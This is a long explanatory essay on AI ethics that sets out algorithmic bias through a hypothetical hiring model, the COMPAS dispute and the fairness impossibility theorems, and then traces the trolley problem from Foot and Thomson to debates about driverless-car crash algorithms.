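# Algorithmic bias and the trolley problem as ethical challenges for AI

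## Two ethical challenges for AI: biased data and forced choices between lives

Algorithmic bias and the trolley problem are two standard topics in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Algorithmic bias occurs when a system consistently treats groups of people differently in a way that is unfair or needs justifying. It often comes from the data, since a program that learns from past decisions can repeat whatever was unfair in them. The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may cause one death to prevent several. It entered discussions of AI through driverless cars, which have no human ready to take over. Such a car might be unable to avoid hitting somebody, and its makers might have decided in advance whom it would hit.

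AI ethics is a young field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the first publications on robot ethics appeared in the early 2000s, and the first conference on AI ethics took place in 2012. Research on one of the field's two standard problems, algorithmic bias, draws on statistics, computer science and discrimination law. The other, the trolley problem, comes from a 1967 essay about abortion.

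### Learning from past decisions

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules that the computer follows, whereas a machine learning system derives its rules from examples, called the training data. Each example has features (what was known about the case beforehand) and a label (the recorded outcome that the system is to predict). The system adjusts its rules until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, then applies those rules to new cases whose outcomes are not yet known.

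Somebody has to choose the label, and the lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016) warn that the right choice is often not obvious. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may have no record of how sick they are, only of what their care cost. If it uses cost, cost becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. A system can also use proxies that nobody chose. Where people live is often related to their ethnicity or income, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists the use of home location as a proxy for both among its striking cases of machine bias.

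A hypothetical hiring model shows how biased data can lead to biased decisions. A firm has records of 2,000 past applications, half from men and half from women. In each half, 400 applicants could do the job well. The firm's managers interviewed 300 of the capable men, 150 of the capable women, and nobody else. The firm then trains a model on these records to choose whom to interview, using "invited" as the label. Capable men had a 75% chance of an invitation, and capable women had a 37.5% chance. If the firm sets the model to accept everyone whose predicted chance is above 50%, it will accept all 400 capable men and none of the capable women, a greater disparity than in the managers' own decisions.

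The model still scores well on standard tests, agreeing with the managers' decisions in 1,750 of the 2,000 cases, or 87.5%. A rule that accepted every capable applicant of either sex would agree in only 1,650 cases, or 82.5%, because accepting the 250 capable women whom the managers turned away would count as 250 errors. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) attributes this problem to the use of training data as the ground truth. Standard tests compare the model's output with the biased decisions themselves, so a model that copies the bias scores higher than one that avoids it.

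Deleting the column for sex may not remove the bias, because other details in an application can act as proxies for sex even if no one at the firm intends them to. Suppose that 320 of the 400 capable women mention a women's college or a women's sports team in their applications, and that the managers treated these women just as they treated the other 80. Capable applicants who mentioned such a college or team then had a 37.5% chance of an invitation, while capable applicants who didn't had a chance of about 69%. Even without the column for sex, the model will reject the 320 women who mentioned one and accept the 80 who didn't.

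Changing the label helps more. For example, the firm might train the model to predict how well people perform after a year in the job. But it has that information only about people it hired, and it hired from a pool that its managers had already skewed. Barocas lists this among the hard parts of dealing with tainted examples, because nobody knows how someone would have performed under different, non-discriminatory circumstances.

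### Two senses of "bias"

A statistician could reasonably say that the firm's records are not biased. In statistics, bias is systematic error, a consistent gap between an estimate and the true value. The records cover every application, and the label correctly shows whom the managers invited. Most people would still call the records biased, meaning that the decisions in them were unfair.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, blame some of the confusion about algorithmic bias on the fact that some writers use "bias" as a neutral description and others use it as a term of blame. They prefer the neutral use, in which bias is any deviation from a standard, and then ask which standard is at issue. A system can deviate from a statistical standard, such as the true average in a population, or from a moral one. For example, a model that has seen only summer applications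 may overestimate how many will arrive in winter, which is a statistical bias that probably wrongs nobody.

In *Responsible Data Science*, Stoyanovich teaches with a diagram by Mitchell, Potash and Barocas that distinguishes the world according to the data, the world as it is, and the world as it should and could be. Unrepresentative samples and measurement errors create a statistical gap between the data and the world as it is. Past injustice creates a moral gap between the world as it is and the world as it should be. The invented firm's data have only the moral gap, which is wide, and more records from the same managers would not narrow it.

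The senses are distinct but connected. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson 2022) disputes the claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased, partly by explaining how statistical bias can turn into bias that matters morally. The hiring example shows one way this happens. The data accurately record whom the managers invited, but the firm mistakenly used them to measure who can do the job. For that purpose they contain a large error, because they understate women's ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that, strictly speaking, any dataset is unbiased only for a single kind of question.

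Reducing error can therefore conflict with reducing unfairness. Stoyanovich tells students that designers may sometimes decide to introduce statistical bias to correct for a bias in society. The invented firm would introduce such bias, relative to its chosen label, if it replaced the rule that agrees with its managers 87.5% of the time with the fairer rule that agrees 82.5% of the time.

### The trolley cases and what they were for

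The runaway tram comes from the British moral philosopher Philippa Foot. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) examined a principle that Catholic writers used to allow some operations that end a pregnancy and forbid others. According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes knowingly cause harm as a side effect, even if it would be wrong to intend that harm as a goal or as a means to one. Foot used pairs of cases to test whether the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm matters that much morally.

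In one case, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer it onto one of two narrow tracks. Five people are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. In a parallel case, rioters are holding five hostages and demanding a culprit for a crime. The real culprit is unknown, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person's death would save five others. Yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most are appalled at the idea of framing someone innocent. Intuitive judgements like these about what is right in a particular described case are called case verdicts. Cases in which someone can prevent harm to several people only by harming fewer are called sacrificial dilemmas.

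A defender of double effect would say that the driver foresees a death but does not need it, while the judge needs it. If the man on the track survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not try to kill him, but the judge would have to find another way to kill his victim if hanging failed.

Foot had once found this convincing, but came to prefer an explanation based on the difference between negative duties (not to injure people) and positive duties (to help them). The driver will injure someone either way, so he faces only negative duties, and the sensible course is to do the least injury. The judge would have to injure one man to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

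The two explanations agree on the cases so far, so Foot needed one where they give different answers. In her example, doctors at a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom they cannot move. His death would be a side effect of no use to anyone, so an appeal to intention gives no reason to stop, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that our judgments in these cases depend mostly on the distinction between avoiding injury and bringing aid, and rather little on whether the harm is intended or merely foreseen.

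This conclusion was limited. Foot offered no general rule about when numbers should decide, and claimed only that someone who rejects double effect need not always let the size of the evil be the guide. Foot treated the answer to the tram case as obvious and used it as a fixed point. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, similarly argues that the case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never meant it as one. Foot also acknowledged that the case was artificial, since in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die, but deliberately set this uncertainty aside to examine intention alone.

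Even Foot's supporting verdicts were open to dispute. Foot thought that doctors with a scarce drug must save five patients who each need a little rather than one who needs it all. In a reply printed after the essay, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed, asking which of the five would be wronged if the drug went to the one.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) and gave it most of its later form. According to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020), she also introduced the footbridge case in that paper. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, then challenged Foot's solution with a variant called Bystander at the Switch, now usually just Switch. The driver has fainted, and a bystander next to a switch can send the trolley onto a side track where one workman stands. A driver who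 did nothing would kill five people, because he was driving the trolley, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets them die.

So the bystander has to choose between killing one and letting five die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought the bystander may throw it, and that the principle is therefore false. But then something else has to explain why a surgeon, who faces the same kind of choice, may not cut up a healthy visitor to provide organs for five dying patients.

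The difference may be that the surgeon uses the visitor's body, while the bystander doesn't need the workman. Thomson also tested this explanation, by imagining that the side track loops back to the main line, so that the trolley would reach the five if the lone workman's body didn't stop it. The bystander now needs the workman to be there, but Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference.

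In Footbridge, which Thomson's 1985 paper calls Fat Man, you stand on a bridge above the line, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very heavy man into its path. As in Switch, the threat to five people would fall on one instead. Thomson reports that everybody who heard the case said that pushing him would be wrong. The proposed explanation is that toppling a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he comes to no harm, whereas switching a trolley to another track does not in itself violate anyone's rights. On this account, people may redirect an existing threat towards fewer victims, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves infringe the victims' rights. Thomson admitted that she could not clearly explain why this exemption should exist.

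Philosophers find these cases useful because the usual verdicts, that it is permissible to throw the switch but not to push the man, fit no simple rule. On a consequentialist view, whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are compared with those of the alternatives. Someone who holds a simple version of this view, and only counts deaths, should push the man as readily as throw the switch. On a deontological view, some acts are wrong because they break a duty or violate a right, even when they would have better results. Thomson borrows a phrase for this idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that rights "trump" utilities. Someone who holds a simple version of this view, on which killing is always forbidden, should neither push the man nor throw the switch.

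At this stage, the evidence for those verdicts was Thomson's own reaction and the reactions of people Thomson asked. Thomson later gave up a central verdict, the one on Switch, which teachers tend to present as the easy case. In a 2008 paper, "Turning the Trolley", Thomson argued that the bystander may not throw the switch. Kamm (2024), a philosopher known for work on such cases, examines that paper's suggestion that the difference between killing and letting die may make the trolley problem disappear.

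### How introductions pair the two

People who learn about these problems through AI usually learn about both together. FutureLearn's *What is AI ethics?*, a page from a University of Twente course, uses them as its only two examples. In the first, a driverless car takes a curve at high speed in a narrow street as someone steps into the road. It can hit a wall and endanger its passengers, or continue and endanger the pedestrian. The page presents the trolley problem, with five people on one track and one on the other, as a classical version of the same dilemma. The second example is recruitment software. If a system uses a firm's top thirty employees as its benchmark, and the firm has long had few women, the system will keep favoring men. According to the page, Amazon had to suspend a hiring tool that ranked women's applications at the bottom.

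The pairing extends beyond one course. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers trolley-like crashes and machine bias in consecutive sections. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, a 2017 paper on teaching, lists in its references both a 2015 magazine article, "Why self-driving cars must be programmed to kill", and "Machine Bias", a 2016 investigation of software that predicts who will commit crimes. These few texts do not show how common the pairing is, but they do show that it was available to teachers early on and has remained in reference works.

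The Twente page presents a single trolley case, without the judge or the footbridge. Foot and Thomson always used at least two cases, because they were asking what explains the difference between them. A single case naturally raises the question of what the right answer is, and the page sets out competing answers: that losing one life is better than losing five, that nobody may weigh lives against each other at all, and that refusing to choose is itself a choice. The page therefore treats the case as a decision to be settled rather than a way to compare principles. A teaching worksheet from Women in Parenthesis (2020), a project on Foot and other women philosophers of the period, makes the related complaint that people usually use the problem to convey the basics of consequentialism, although Foot's own use of it was far more subtle.

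### A defect to remove and a choice to program

The two problems involve different views of what has gone wrong and who should do what about it. Writers on bias mostly treat it as a defect to be found and removed. On this view, the recruitment tool was supposed to be fair, and the data made it unfair. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, however, that most researchers doubt anyone will ever build a fully unbiased system, so they aim to reduce bias rather than eliminate it.

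The crash dilemma is discussed differently, because the imagined car has no fault that an engineer could repair. Every option open to it harms someone, and it has no instruction for choosing among them. The "ethics settings" proposal, which the same encyclopedia describes, would supply one by determining how cars respond when lives are at stake. The Twente page goes further and suggests that accidents do not exist for such cars, because the software will respond somehow to every situation and even a random response would be something its designers intended.

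The problems also appear at different scales. In the invented firm, a capable woman who is rejected cannot tell from her letter that anything is wrong. The managers sent the same letter to 100 capable men. The unfairness becomes visible only when someone compares the groups across hundreds of decisions, which is how auditors have found it in real systems. The crash dilemma, by contrast, is a single event involving one car and a few people, and a reader can judge it without knowing anything about the car's other journeys.

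Correcting bias in an AI system involves choices between values, much like those people associate with the trolley problem. Removing a defect requires a standard of what the system would be like without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, technical repairs for bias need a mathematical notion of fairness, which is hard to come by. Somebody must also choose the label the system is trained to predict, and decide how much agreement with past decisions to give up for fairer treatment. The textbook chapter *A broader view of discrimination* covers a wide range of measures against unfairness, and only a small fraction of them are technical fixes.

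In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) objects that a self-driving car never faces a single clean choice with known results. It makes a long sequence of small decisions, each based on incomplete information and estimates of what will probably happen next. If this is right, engineers make the morally important choices when they decide what the software should pursue and avoid in general. Like the effects of bias, the effects of these choices may be visible only in aggregate, across many journeys. Philosophers disagree about whether verdicts on trolley cases can guide such work at all. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, gathered the public's verdicts on imagined crashes.

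People who treat bias as a defect assume that bad data have distorted a correct decision, while those who treat a crash as a dilemma assume that the car selects a victim at some moment. It is unclear whether either assumption matches how machines decide.

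## Mathematical proofs about fair prediction

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, was biased against Black people. The company Northpointe makes COMPAS, and officials across the United States use it in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. The score is based on a questionnaire that covers matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race.

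For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anyone above 4 as flagged. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk.

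Northpointe replied that a COMPAS rating meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. According to Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), they showed that each score corresponded to about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

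*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing error had raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's two-year file from 36.2% to 45.1%. The 63% and 59% are therefore probably too high. But the error does not explain the dispute, because it hardly changed the figures behind the accusation. Each of those figures compares people who had the same outcome, so having too many reoffenders in the file does not affect them much.

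### What each side was measuring

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag. A system has equal error rates if both rates are the same in every group, a standard that COMPAS failed.

Northpointe relied on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs. Equal predictive value means that this share is the same in every group. Calibration is a related standard for the scores themselves, before a cutoff determines who is flagged. In each group, about 70% of the people with a predicted risk of 70% should reoffend. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 instead of probabilities, so the test for COMPAS is only whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. A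 calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values, for example if most flagged people score 9 in one group and 5 in the other.

People have understandable reasons to want each of these. A defendant who was never going to reoffend can reasonably object to being more likely to be flagged than a similar person of another race. A judge needs a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, and otherwise has a reason to take race into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the maxim of treating like cases alike does not decide between these demands, because people can be alike in what they will do or in the score they received, and the maxim supports equal treatment in both senses.

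### The arithmetic of the conflict

Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, the base rate being the share for whom the outcome in fact occurs. Then pN people reoffend. The system correctly flags all of them except the fraction FNR, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. The PPV then determines how many wrong flags there are. If 60% of flags are correct, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying gives the total number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

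FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, everything on the right side of the equation is the same for both except p/(1 − p), so different base rates produce different false positive rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the base rates are 50% and 20%, and both groups have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
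| – flagged | 300 | 120 |
| – missed | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| – wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| – correctly left alone | 300 | 720 |
| PPV | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False negative rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Chouldechova shows how this could affect sentencing under a simple policy that gives flagged people the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If the two sentences differ by two years, people in group A who would not reoffend will serve an average of 0.6 years (about seven months) more than their counterparts in group B.

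The designers could try to equalize the false positive rates, but they would have to give up something else. They could flag far fewer people in group A, so that only 50 of the 500 who do not reoffend are flagged. With the PPV still at 60%, the system would then correctly flag only 75 reoffenders in that group and miss the other 425. Or they could let the false positive rate in group B rise to 40%. Group B would then have 320 wrong flags alongside the 120 correct ones, and a flagged person's risk of reoffending would be 27% in group B and 60% in group A.

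In the Broward County data, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the formula would give a false positive rate of about 27% for white defendants. The actual false positive rates were 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap. However, the base rates count arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime.

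### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova concluded that when base rates differ between two groups, a system with equal predictive value for both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. An exception is a system that never flags anyone wrongly, such as a perfect predictor, because its false positive rate is zero for both groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores under three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not reoffend. The last two conditions resemble equal error rates. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

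*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a general proof, which this example follows using the base rates from the table. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so the averages must be 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Suppose that people who reoffend have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend have the same average score, y, in both groups. Then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A, and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 in group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every reoffender has a score of 1 and everybody else has a score of 0.

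Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee that a useful system will meet them. If both groups have a base rate of 30%, for example, giving everybody a score of 0.3 meets the conditions but is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal, so relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much.

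The theorem applies to human judges who estimate risk as much as it does to software. The conflict can also arise without bad data. The hiring firm's model went wrong because the managers' decisions were a poor label for ability, and a better label would have helped. In the example with two groups, the conflict remains even when every label is correct. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and programmers have no special expertise in that.

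The theorems also imply that some definitions of bias are too broad. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, call a system biased if at least one widely accepted fairness metric shows a disparity between groups. By that definition, practically every useful predictor is biased wherever base rates differ, so the term no longer distinguishes carelessly built systems from carefully built ones.

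### Looking for a way around

Psychologists and statisticians knew about this kind of conflict decades before COMPAS. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. Work on the problem has continued into 2026, and some researchers are looking for ways to limit the harm.

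Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how much unfairness has to remain. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each group. They add the miscalibration within groups to the differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, giving more weight where both groups are well represented. The sum always equals what they call the "total unfairness budget", which is the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups are spread across the outcomes. Halving the squared error would halve the budget. In the example above, group A makes up 71% of the people who reoffend and 38% of those who do not, so the multiplier is 0.33.

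Better prediction reduces the total unfairness. A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift unfairness from one criterion to another, and a repair that lowers accuracy increases the total. But departures from fairness in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so the total can be small even when there is serious unfairness at particular scores. Someone still has to decide how to divide the remaining unfairness among the criteria.

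The classic theorems treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead model people who respond to incentives, for example by obeying a rule more often when the fine is larger. Their procedure first equalizes error rates, partly by randomizing some decisions. It then adjusts the consequences of being flagged until both groups break the rule equally often. With equal base rates, the system can have both equal error rates and equal predictive value. However, two people with the same classification may face different penalties because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty note that income-scaled fines already work somewhat like this. But most people would find a court setting penalties by race much worse than unequal error rates. The result also requires that people know the consequences and can change their behavior,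 and these conditions are hard to meet when a score is based partly on a person's past.

Matsui Smola and Smola reach the more pessimistic conclusion that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a system is fair. Their proof represents each criterion as a direction, and the difference between the two groups' data as another. A system meets a criterion if the two directions are at right angles, so that the criterion picks up none of the difference. However many criteria a system meets, any remaining difference between the groups violates some further criterion, even if the base rates are equal. Removing the differences from the data doesn't solve the problem. When base rates differ, features stripped of all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, no longer predict the outcome. Removing only some of that information is possible, but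 it reduces predictive power.

The theorem is correct, but I think its name for what is left over, "residual unfairness", is doing a lot of work.

Almost any measurable property whose average differs between the groups can serve as the violated criterion, even if no one would connect it with justice. For example, if two groups of defendants differed only in how their ages were distributed, that difference would qualify, but whether it is unfair is a moral question.

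### Coins in two rooms

Another response to the theorems is to deny that fairness requires all of these criteria. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven of them against an imagined case. Each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the labeled chance as the risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do better. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair.

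Suppose that 12 people in room A have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 coins labeled 0.6 and 10 labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The predictive values also differ, at 75% and 60%, and calibration is the only one of the eleven criteria that the predictions satisfy.

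The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 50%. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness, although violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong. He does not claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness. Calibration can even require an algorithm to use group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that those in room A had a 10% chance of heads and those in room B a 30% chance, only an algorithm that used the room could be calibrated.

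Hedden's method is close to Foot's. He strips away the complications of real life, treats the verdict on the simplified case as obvious, and uses it to reject a general principle. A single imagined counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary, but not that it is unnecessary for COMPAS, because a feature missing from the rooms might make it necessary in that case.

### People and history

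Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, think that one such feature is the source of the probabilities. You can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times, but you can't repeatedly release the same defendant and count the new offenses, so a risk score relies on data about other people who seem similar. Viganò and colleagues argue that this conflicts with a person's right to be treated as an individual. Other considerations can override that right, but a fair prediction may then have to meet extra conditions about who bears the harm of mistakes, and equal error rates could be one of them.

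This leaves the question open for most machine learning, which is all the reply is meant to do, but it does not show that equal error rates are required. Hedden also has a second version of the case that seems to avoid much of the objection. It uses any calibrated algorithm that predicts real behavior from people's real features, and assigns those people to the two rooms at random. The error rates can still differ between the rooms, yet it is hard to see how anyone has been treated unfairly because of their room.

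Random assignment makes that verdict easy to reach, but it is also the most vulnerable part of the argument. It guarantees that people's rooms have nothing to do with how they came to have their features. Hedden acknowledges that race, by contrast, has been a basis of oppression and affects the features people have, but he maintains that a counterexample need not be realistic. His critics reply that the history he leaves out can change what fairness requires.

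Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that standards for predictions can depend on the actual social situation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Past injustice might be the reason a group resembles room B, with its many close calls. The encyclopedia also describes Grant's argument that poor people who would repay a loan often lack the features lenders take as signs of reliability, so they struggle to show that they differ from others in their neighborhood. A lender's extra mistakes about them are then harder to dismiss as the kind of bad luck in the coin example.

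Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that relying on algorithmic systems is procedurally unjust where there is background structural injustice. Calibration does not prevent this. If discrimination has left Black families with less wealth, a bank with accurate data and a perfectly calibrated score can still perpetuate the effects of that discrimination each time it refuses them a loan.

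These objections weaken the inference from the rooms to COMPAS, but they do not show that fairness always requires equal error rates. They give reasons to care about the errors a particular group suffers, and how strong those reasons are depends on the history and on the harm the errors do. Hedden would attribute the unfairness to the surrounding society or to the decisions, not to the prediction itself. But he accepts that the best response may be to change how officials act on the scores, for example by using different risk thresholds for different groups, or to reform the conditions that produced the different base rates.

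Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that the argument over formulas is worth having in this form, because the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Suppose, for example, that a county used COMPAS to decide who gets help with housing and work after an arrest, instead of who stays in jail. The false positive rates would still be 45% and 23%, but a wrong flag would give a Black defendant help he did not strictly need.

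## Philosophical arguments from imagined cases to machines

Hedden's critics mostly accept his verdict about the coins, but doubt that any conclusion about defendants follows from it. Since about 2015, when the comparison between trolleys and driverless cars became popular, philosophers have similarly disagreed about whether judgments about trolley cases apply to the cars.

The philosopher James Wilson uses two terms from the experimental sciences to separate questions about thought experiments that are easy to confuse. A thought experiment has internal validity if people's verdict is sound for the imagined case itself, and external validity if the verdict still holds outside the story. A drug trial lacks internal validity if the researchers put the sicker patients in one group, which makes the result wrong even for the people in the trial. It lacks external validity if the researchers ran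 it perfectly on healthy young men but learned little about frail old women.

Most critics of the trolley comparison question its external validity. They are willing to grant that the bystander may throw the switch, but ask why that should matter to a car manufacturer. Others doubt the verdicts in the trolley cases themselves.

### What differs between a trolley and a car

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a crash that at first looks much like Switch. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a driverless car carrying five passengers. The collision would kill all five, and the car can avoid it only by swerving onto the sidewalk, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. Nobody in the car could take over in time, so the manufacturer has to prepare the car for such situations. But Nyholm and Smids advise looking for guidance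 outside the trolley literature, because the designers face a very different decision from the bystander's.

Unlike the bystander, who knows what will happen on each track, the car's software has only estimates. It cannot detect how heavily loaded the truck is or predict whether the driver will brake half a second before the impact. The road may be slippery, some passengers may not be wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may jump clear. These uncertainties can change the moral verdict. Many people who would refuse to hit the pedestrian if that were certain to kill him might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five others. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that Noah Goodall independently made the same point in a 2016 paper that recommended thinking about risk management instead of trolleys.

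The bystander is also alone and has seconds to act. Many people, including engineers, lawyers and regulators, decide over several years how a car will behave in a crash. They can consider anything they think relevant, and they can change the software later. Nyholm and Smids allow that different principles may suit the two situations. Minimizing the expected number of deaths seems more reasonable as a plan made in advance than as a standard for judging what a frightened driver did in an instant.

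Trolley cases also set aside legal responsibility. According to Nyholm, philosophy students presented with the trolley problem often ask whether the person who pushes the man would go to jail, and the teacher usually tells them to ignore that. Allen Wood, a philosopher critical of such cases, objects that the law forbids bystanders to touch railway switches at all, and would hold them criminally responsible for any deaths they caused. The article *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* makes a similar point about cars. A philosopher can ignore criminal law when testing the doctrine of double effect, but anyone deciding how a car should drive in San Francisco or Guangzhou has to take it into account.

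Responsibility for causing the crash also matters. The people on the trolley tracks are equally innocent, but a real crash often begins with someone's recklessness. Nyholm reports that Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen think this difference is important because it can seem fair for the person who created a danger to bear more of the risk.

Finally, the designers are setting a policy rather than deciding a single case as the bystander does. The same software may run in a million cars, so their decision about the truck will apply wherever a car's sensors give similar readings. They are also deciding on behalf of the people inside the car, who may have paid for it, whereas the bystander is in no danger and is not acting for customers.

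The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that such crashes could happen. As Keeling (2019) explains the argument in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a trolley-style dilemma, and a car moving fast enough to be in one probably lacks the control to choose. The harms are also likely to be unequal at low speed, because hitting a wall might only injure a passenger, while hitting a pedestrian might still be fatal.

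### Writing the differences into the case

Basl and Behrends point out in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that philosophers can invent a switch that has only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, or specify the legal consequences for the person who pulls it. Philosophers could include the other differences by describing a railway board that must decide, years in advance, how the automatic switches on all its lines will respond to runaway trolleys. The switches sometimes fail, the victims' families can sue, and some of the people at risk are paying passengers. This is still a trolley case, and it has all the features that Nyholm and Smids found missing.

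However, the railway board case is harder to judge than Switch. People usually know at once what they think about Switch, but before judging the board's decision they would probably want to know how often trolleys run away and why nobody has fixed the brakes. A case detailed enough to match the designers' decision is about as hard to judge as the decision itself. The reply therefore succeeds in defending thought experiments in general, but it does not show that the familiar verdicts apply to cars.

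Keeling defends the simple cases differently, by comparing them to the ideal gas law. The law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law still describes many real gases well. Simple moral cases might likewise show which features of an act make it right or wrong, and those features could matter in messier situations too. On this view, the usefulness of trolley cases doesn't depend on whether a driverless car will ever face one.

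Keeling mainly argues against a claim by the researchers De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez that the chief safety goal of any driver, human or machine, is to avoid harm. He takes this to mean that nothing but harm matters morally. If so, a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one for his organs would have to do it. Keeling also imagines a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd of pedestrians. A nearby driverless car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. Accelerating would cause fewer deaths, yet Keeling thinks braking is surely permissible. Part of the explanation may be that the car would kill the motorcyclist but would only let the pedestrians die.

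This reading of De Freitas and colleagues is uncharitable, since an engineer can make avoiding harm the main safety goal without believing that nothing else matters. But the method is sound for this purpose. As with Hedden's coins, a single imagined case can refute a claim that only one thing ever matters, if the verdict on the case is correct.

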